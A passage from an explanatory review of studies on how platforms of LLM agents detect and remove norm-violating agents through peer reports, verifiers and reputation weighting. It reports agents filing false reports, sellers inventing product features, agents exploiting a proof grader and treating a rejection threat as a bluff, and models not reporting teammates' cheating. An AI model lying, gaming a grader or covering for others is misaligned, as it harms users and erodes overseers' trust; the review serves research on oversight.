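An agent that files 300 reports and wants to stay at 2/3 can include 100 false ones if false and true reports have equal weight, 42 if false reports weigh three times as much, and 9 if their weight escalates. These figures assume that the verifier is always right.

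In the fourth and fifth designs, an agent that lies about others loses influence but is not removed for lying alone. It is removed only if someone reports it for breaking a norm and the verifier agrees.

### Measuring wrongful removals

Ye and Steinhardt track two rates, because a design could catch every violator by removing every agent. The true positive rate is the share of violators that a design removes, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant agents it removes. If a design removes 12 of 16 violators and 4 of 16 compliant agents, the rates are 75 and 25 percent. A separate judge, GPT-5 mini, labels an agent a violator if it commits at least one clear violation during the run.

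The false positive rate matters most where violators are rare. At the same rates, on a platform with 5 violators and 95 compliant agents, the design would remove about 4 violators and 24 compliant agents, so roughly six of every seven removals would be wrong. Fewer violators would presumably file fewer false reports, which should lower the false positive rate, but in all these experiments violators made up half the population.

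To compare designs, Ye and Steinhardt plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as removals accumulate, then divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range. A score of 1 is no better than chance. A design that always removes violators at three times the rate it removes compliant agents scores 3. The score doesn't show how many violators a design catches, because removing 3 percent of violators and 1 percent of compliant agents also gives a 3.

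### How the five designs compared

Three settings and four kinds of bad agent make 12 combinations, each averaged over eight random seeds.

| Setting and type of bad agent | Remove on any report | Verify first | Remove failed reporters | Weight by reliability | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
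| Marketing, hint about removal | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint about removal | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
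| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint about removal | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Escalation ranked first in four of the 12 combinations, second in seven and a very close third in one. Its lowest score was 1.77. In eight of the combinations, it also used less of the verifier's time than verifying every report did.

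Removing agents whose reports were rejected was the best design in five combinations, but in another it had the worst score in the table, 0.72. In all five, a prompt had hinted at or ordered the misuse of reports. Bad agents then file so many false reports that a rejected report is good evidence against whoever filed it. With fine-tuned chatbots, a rejected report was poor evidence, and the design removed compliant agents at a higher rate than violators. An operator who knows that attackers will file many false reports could reasonably choose this design, but one who doesn't know what to expect is better off with escalation.

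Small differences in the table probably mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran escalation with four seeds to test other values of k, the marketing setting with fine-tuned agents gave 3.40 instead of 2.76 at the same k of 3. In several rows, escalation and equal weights differ by less than that. Escalation beat equal weights in 10 of 12 combinations, which is better evidence of its advantage. The rerun supports a k above 1, since 1 was never the best value, but gives little evidence of how far above.

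### Why honest mistakes matter

A verifier that is usually right can still do a lot of harm over many reports. Suppose it gets one case in ten wrong, independently each time. If an upheld report leads to the target's removal, a compliant agent that is falsely reported ten times has a 65 percent chance of being removed. If a rejected report also leads to the reporter's removal, an agent that files ten accurate reports runs the same risk, which it could have avoided by staying silent. Removing agents whose reports are rejected therefore makes it risky to serve the group by reporting, and agents that work this out have a reason to become second-order free riders.

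Escalation avoids this immediate risk, but because the penalty keeps growing, any agent with a constant error rate eventually loses its influence. An honest agent that is wrong one time in ten would have a reliability of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. With equal weights, its reliability would stay near 0.9. Runs of 15 rounds are too short for this to matter much, but a platform that runs for months would need to let old mistakes expire.

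Another remedy is to ignore the amount of error that honest conduct normally produces. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated marketplace where language-model sellers wrote product listings and often invented features. The platform couldn't check the products and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. Its penalty to a seller's reputation was

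c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate that the platform tolerates and c sets the general severity. The term with r, the seller's current reputation, makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers check less. Mistaken complaints came from about 5 percent of satisfied buyers, and the platform tolerated 7.5 percent. A seller with a complaint rate of 12 percent would thus pay only for the excess of 4.5 points.

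Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. Under five penalties without a tolerance, they kept between 89 and 96 percent, with 96 percent under a rule like the one Jøsang and Ismail proposed. A tolerance does let a careful liar cheat a little, but the models exceeded it even when Yang and colleagues told them to stay just within the limit. Between 47 and 77 percent of the features they added were still false, and they were penalized.

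The two ideas could work together. A reporting system might start escalating only when an agent's reports fail more often than honest agents' reports usually do. Nobody has tested this combination, and the operator would first have to estimate how often honest agents' reports fail, for instance by having people check a sample.

### Whether agents report at all

All five designs depend on agents that volunteer reports. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of agents coding tasks that they could not solve honestly, while a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports to the user, depending on the model and condition. The other five models did so in 0 to 20 percent. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message,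 so its results are not evidence of whether it would report cheating it knew about. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat made little difference to the reporting rate, which was 31 percent with the notice and 29 percent without it.

Unlike the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's study, these agents had not been asked to report on their teammates, so reporting rates could be much higher on a platform with a clear duty to report. Still, the rates differed between models, so a few agents in a mixed group may file most of the accurate reports. A design that removes agents whose reports fail would put those few at the greatest risk.

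Accurate reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, and a way to exploit it spread through a shared library. Twenty-four agents objected without being told to, some by auditing the library or filing complaints. The researchers read the complaints only after the run. By then the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, and one had concluded that the threat to reject cheats' work was a bluff.

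### The verifier and the missing appeal

No weighting of reporters can correct a verifier that is wrong about the accused agent. If the verifier upholds a false report, the program removes an innocent agent and rates the liar as more reliable. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the verifier itself, but they did not test this. The verifier is fairly obviously vulnerable because it receives the reporter's reason but no response from the accused.

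The judge used for scoring makes mistakes too. Ye and Steinhardt compared its labels with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and the two agreed on 81 to 89 percent of agents. Most disagreements were violations that the weaker judge had missed. The stronger model found violations by 13 percent of the agents that the weaker judge had labelled compliant in the marketing setting, 28 percent in the chatbot setting and 37 percent in the fishery. Some apparently wrongful removals and apparently false reports may therefore have been justified.

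Dividing agents into good and bad is a simplification that favors removal. An agent built to break norms will probably do so again, so the group loses little by removing it permanently. On a real platform, many agents would break a norm occasionally, through carelessness or because of a badly written instruction, and they would be permanently removed too. The comparison also measures only which agents each design removes, not whether the threat of removal makes the remaining agents behave better.

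The removed agents could not appeal. Ye and Steinhardt suggest milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or reduced visibility, though they note that these would deter violations less. They also suggest a first check that uses little compute, followed by one that uses more. An operator could combine these ideas by suspending an agent when the small verifier upholds a report, then having a stronger model review the case before the removal becomes permanent. The stronger model would run only on upheld reports, which limits the extra compute. If it overturned the verdict, the program would also have to correct the reporters' records, or the false report would still count as valid.

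An appeal should rest on logged actions rather than the accused agent's own account. In ALIGN, cooperation collapsed with three of the eight models when donors could publish their own accounts of what they had done. A log would show how many fish an agent took. It would help less with a deceptive advertisement, because the reviewer also needs to know what the product can do.
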